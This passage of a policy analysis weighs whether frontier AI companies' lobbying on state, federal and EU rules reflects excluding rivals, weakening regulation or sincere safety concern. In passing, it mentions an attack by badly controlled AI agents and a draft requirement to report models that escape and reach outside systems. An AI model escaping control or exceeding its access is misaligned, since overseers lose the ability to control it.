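- DeepSeek's known models are below 10^26, but American limits on selling advanced chips to China explain that at least as well as a California law does.

This is only weak evidence that the laws do no harm. California's law has been in force for eleven months, New York's has not yet taken effect, and the EU has been able to impose fines only since August. A founder who decided not to build a frontier laboratory would have had no reason to announce it. Outsiders also can't tell whether models cluster just below the compute threshold, because public estimates of training compute are too rough.

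The cost of training is another barrier to newcomers. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites research showing that the cost of the final training run for leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which would take it past $1 billion by 2027. The rise in the price of renting an H100 from $2 to $2.74 an hour adds about $51 million to a run of 10^26 operations. That is nearly three times the highest yearly compliance total estimated above, which excludes security and state fees and applies only to companies that would have to retain an assessor.

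Money isn't always enough to get the chips. According to IBTimes UK, Musk, whose company runs one of the world's largest AI data centres, publicly asked cloud companies in December 2026 to rent him chips that were already running. A start-up looking for 29,000 chips has to compete with him for them.

Skilled people are also scarce, so compliance may hurt newcomers more than the dollar figures suggest. The Future Society's five-person evaluation team would cost less than 2% of what it estimated OpenAI spent on staff to build GPT-4. But a laboratory with 50 employees would have to assign a tenth of its workforce to evaluation for four or five months, including two researchers it had probably hired to improve the model.

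## What the leading AI companies have lobbied for

Compliance costs look too small to keep out many well-funded rivals, but the leading companies may have hoped otherwise when they asked for rules. Their lobbying is therefore a separate test of the regulatory capture claim, because what a company supports should depend on its motive. A company that wants to exclude rivals would support heavy duties and thresholds low enough to cover challengers. One that wants to weaken the rules would support light duties and a federal law that overrides stricter state laws. One that is sincerely worried about catastrophe would support the duties that constrain it most.

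### Licences and SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. He suggested that a compute threshold would be the easiest line to draw, though it might have to fall as algorithms improved. He also said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Two months later Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Senate for a "testing and auditing regime", according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative.

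Altman's licensing proposal is the strongest evidence that leading AI companies wanted to keep out competitors, because newcomers would find a licence requirement harder to meet than any other proposed rule. The proposal is also consistent with sincere concern about frontier risk, since OpenAI had the most capable model at the time and would have been among the first to need a licence.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that Congress should handle such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Elon Musk said that California should probably pass the bill. He had warned about AI for years, but his company xAI was also well behind OpenAI and had less to lose if the leaders slowed down.

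In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Mainly, it wanted the state to punish companies after harm had occurred rather than enforce particular precautions beforehand. Legislators made several of the changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

The exclusion theory does not easily explain this episode. The bill combined a compute threshold with expensive duties, roughly what a company hoping to burden the next challenger would want, yet three of the largest incumbents fought it. If, for illustration, a company seeking exclusion had a 20% chance of opposing SB 1047 and one seeking dilution had a 90% chance, opposition would raise the odds of dilution over exclusion by a factor of 4.5. Anthropic's letters are harder to classify. Its amendments weakened the bill, but a company that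 wanted no bill could have joined the opposition.

### The fight over state laws in 2025

OpenAI moved further from its 2023 position in 2025. In March it asked the White House to relieve AI companies of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. In May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

Anthropic, by contrast, lobbied against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Republicans had put into President Trump's tax bill. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against the bill, which angered White House officials at a time when most technology executives were trying to please them. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* describes Amodei's alternative,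 a federal standard requiring developers of powerful models to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks.

A company trying to weaken the rules would have welcomed the ban. But Amodei's alternative would have required little new from Anthropic. He said that the company already published this information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. Support for a rule that a company already follows is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Amodei answered that companies might stop disclosing as their models became more powerful, and that a law would require both Anthropic and its rivals to continue.

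The same problem affects Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, California's disclosure law, on 8 September 2025. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm, according to *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), written for an Assembly committee. They also stopped requiring developers to publish risk assessments of models used inside the company. These changes all suit incumbents, but not by keeping challengers out.

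Large companies can also object through their trade associations, so their own silence is hard to interpret. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, has Google and Meta as members. Downey, a policy manager there, wrote of the California and New York bills that an audit requirement "would create inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety".

In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the fines in New York's RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies, an argument that critics usually make against Anthropic. The company later backed the Act, along with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI now says it also supports the California and New York laws.

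OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing mainly gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the AI Act, so it is weak evidence of the company's motives.

### Campaign money

Most of the large sums with a known source went to groups that oppose state AI laws. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants national rules instead of state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

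Meta funded its own political groups. It put $65 million into politics and then took back $25 million before the 2026 midterms, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, as quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic also spent more lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones.

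Campaign spending is better evidence of what a company wants than an endorsement, because it costs more. Meta's spending is consistent with an attempt to weaken regulation and very hard to explain as an attempt to build barriers. Andreessen Horowitz's spending isn't evidence about incumbents either way, since the firm invests in their challengers. Anthropic's $20 million is consistent with both sincere concern and a wish to exclude competitors, because either motive would lead it to help candidates who want more regulation.

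### OpenAI's endorsements in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment. If officials could block deployment at those gates, OpenAI had returned to something close to Altman's 2023 position, 16 months after he called requiring official approval before deployment disastrous.

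OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) found that all four had already reached the governor and that he signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day. These audit laws don't require any developer to buy an audit. AB 1864 regulates companies that make synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119 would require AI companies to undergo audits, which would cover child safety in companion chatbots. These endorsements are weak evidence of any motive because they came so late and most of the bills cost OpenAI nothing.

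OpenAI's support for the federal FRONTIER Act could cost it more. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a senior executive had endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, and amuse on X, relaying the Washington Examiner, wrote that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the bill. The most demanding of these would require companies to retain a licensed assessor all year. It would apply to roughly five companies, almost certainly including OpenAI, and to no start-ups. A company sincerely concerned about risk would be expected to support such a requirement. But the July text of the bill would also override some state laws, so a company that wanted weaker regulation could accept the audits in exchange. OpenAI's September statement supported continued state initiatives, which counts somewhat against that reading.

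### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic had gone further in June, when it argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Covered developers would need a serious security programme. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder.

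David Sacks, who objected to the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's later bill, said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St. But the framework also requires more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending, and two imaginary companies show how much that money test matters:

- A challenger has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $100 million a year and has spent $500 million on AI in each of the past three years. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be a large developer, with a published framework, a yearly audit and a registration to pay for. Anthropic's framework would exempt it.
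- A bigger company spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, but its largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act would exempt it, and Anthropic's framework would cover it in full.

These tests exempt smaller companies, which a company trying to stop the next challenger would not have wanted. Sacks may still be right about the long run, because the dollar amounts are fixed and the industry is growing quickly. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with tests of capability, which could bring more companies under the rules or fewer. A proposal to drop the money test but keep the 10^25 compute threshold would be strong evidence of an attempt to exclude competitors.

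### The draft bill and the backlash

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson who said that it represented the June framework, but on several points it was weaker:

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the government can block a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
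| Who decides | A government authority, with safeguards against misuse | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Outside evaluators | Government and industry set standards for them | They register with Commerce but certify themselves |
| State laws | Stay unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

By the condition Anthropic had set in June, its own bill was too weak to justify overriding the states.

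*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest account of the objections. The judge would have to decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so Calvin thought a dangerous model might become harder to stop than under existing law. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and any stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

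Charlie Bullock of LawAI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had. He preferred the draft's rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he expected that, if auditors didn't need licences, they would compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he conceded the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised a revision that would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. In the longer version of his reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino defended court approval as a guard against abuse but agreed that the bar must not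 be so high that nobody uses the power. He said that Anthropic had taken the damage thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino also argued that the bill would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. That appears to conflict with the reported clause barring every other federal agency and official from suspending a model, unless the draft exempts those powers. He had a better case against Mowshowitz's objection that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the damage threshold. The objection is correct about the power to block a model, but Cimino said the draft separately required developers to report when a model escapes and gains access to outside systems. The draft would also let a court halt a model's use inside the company, which Mowshowitz acknowledged was a big improvement.

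The draft looks like dilution, but with a motive that the usual theory leaves out. In June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models without a trial or a published standard. Mowshowitz concludes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. Bullock noted that even someone who took safety seriously might limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. That motive explains the court and the strict conditions for blocking a model, but not why evaluators should certify themselves.

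### Pacing the frontier

In September, between the framework and the leak, Amodei (2026) made a much more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly controlled agents could do. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

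The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Economists usually reply that industry leaders more often seek regulation that will bankrupt other companies.

Several critics made that reply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative called the plan a cartel that would benefit Anthropic and other incumbents at the expense of newer companies. Amodei's own statement that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" gives the critics some support. Coordinated limits would also need an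 antitrust waiver, and rivals who are legally allowed to agree to slow down can all save money they would otherwise spend on racing each other.

Support from xAI and Google DeepMind complicates the claim that pacing simply favours whoever is ahead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch them. If pacing kept the companies in that order, xAI and Google DeepMind had good reason to object. Their support may not mean much, however. Musk's entire response was "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, whereas Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI.

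Evaluation could become a barrier for smaller companies if the law required what the leading companies do now. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work, or $200 million a year. If all of that money pays for evaluation, it is more than ten times the highest estimate in the previous section for a full-time assessor. A company spending $1 billion a year on AI would have to use a fifth of its budget to match it. The magazine also objects that METR, another evaluator Amodei favours, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but a government licence for evaluators would be a better safeguard than relying on either party's word.

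Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of development. According to a summary on the conservative site Hot Air, he now wanted evaluators to come from the government or hold a government licence, and officials to be able to block models that were too capable for their safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states "free to go further in most areas", and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

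Those positions reverse the most criticised parts of the October draft. Amodei may have been persuaded, or he may have changed his position because the Democrats had just won Congress. The revised bill will be better evidence than the essay, because legislators can vote on its wording.

The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors. This would probably slow the leaders most. If a company produced such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of AI research half the time. A challenger whose models only matched existing ones might not have to wait. Anthropic also says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. One critic quoted by Hot Air suspects that the company simply missed its schedule, and outsiders cannot check.

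### Setting the record against the three theories

| Action | Exclusion | Dilution | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI proposes licences (2023) | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047 (2024) | Does not fit | Fits | Fits poorly |
| OpenAI seeks relief from state laws (2025) | Does not fit | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Anthropic fights the ban on state laws (2025) | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
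| Meta funds campaigns against state rules (2025–26) | Does not fit | Fits | Fits poorly |
| OpenAI backs federal audits (2026) | Fits poorly | Fits if states lose power | Fits |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Fits poorly | Does not fit | Fits |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits in part |
| Anthropic's pacing essays (2026) | Fits in part | Does not fit | Fits |

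Wherever exclusion fits a company's lobbying, sincere concern fits too, because both motives lead a company to ask for more regulation. The best way to separate them is to look at whom the company would exempt, and since 2025 both OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals have mostly exempted small developers. Amodei makes this defence, saying that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Only dilution fits Meta's record well, and the same is true of much of OpenAI's record before 2026. Sincere concern fits Anthropic's record best until the October draft. That change suggests either that the motives can coexist in one company or that Anthropic's lobbyists and its chief executive want somewhat different things.

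A company's motives don't determine whether a rule is good. A competent audit finds the same faults whatever OpenAI's reasons for supporting it, and Google's commercial interest in opposing SB 1047 did not make that bill wise. A company's support is still some evidence of who expects to gain, since the company knows its own costs and plans better than legislators do. But that support has to be judged against the alternatives the company expects. An incumbent may back a bill that it expects to lose money on because it thinks the next one would cost more. In September 2026, OpenAI's alternatives to private audits included both no law at all and Representative Gottheimer's plan for mandatory government review.
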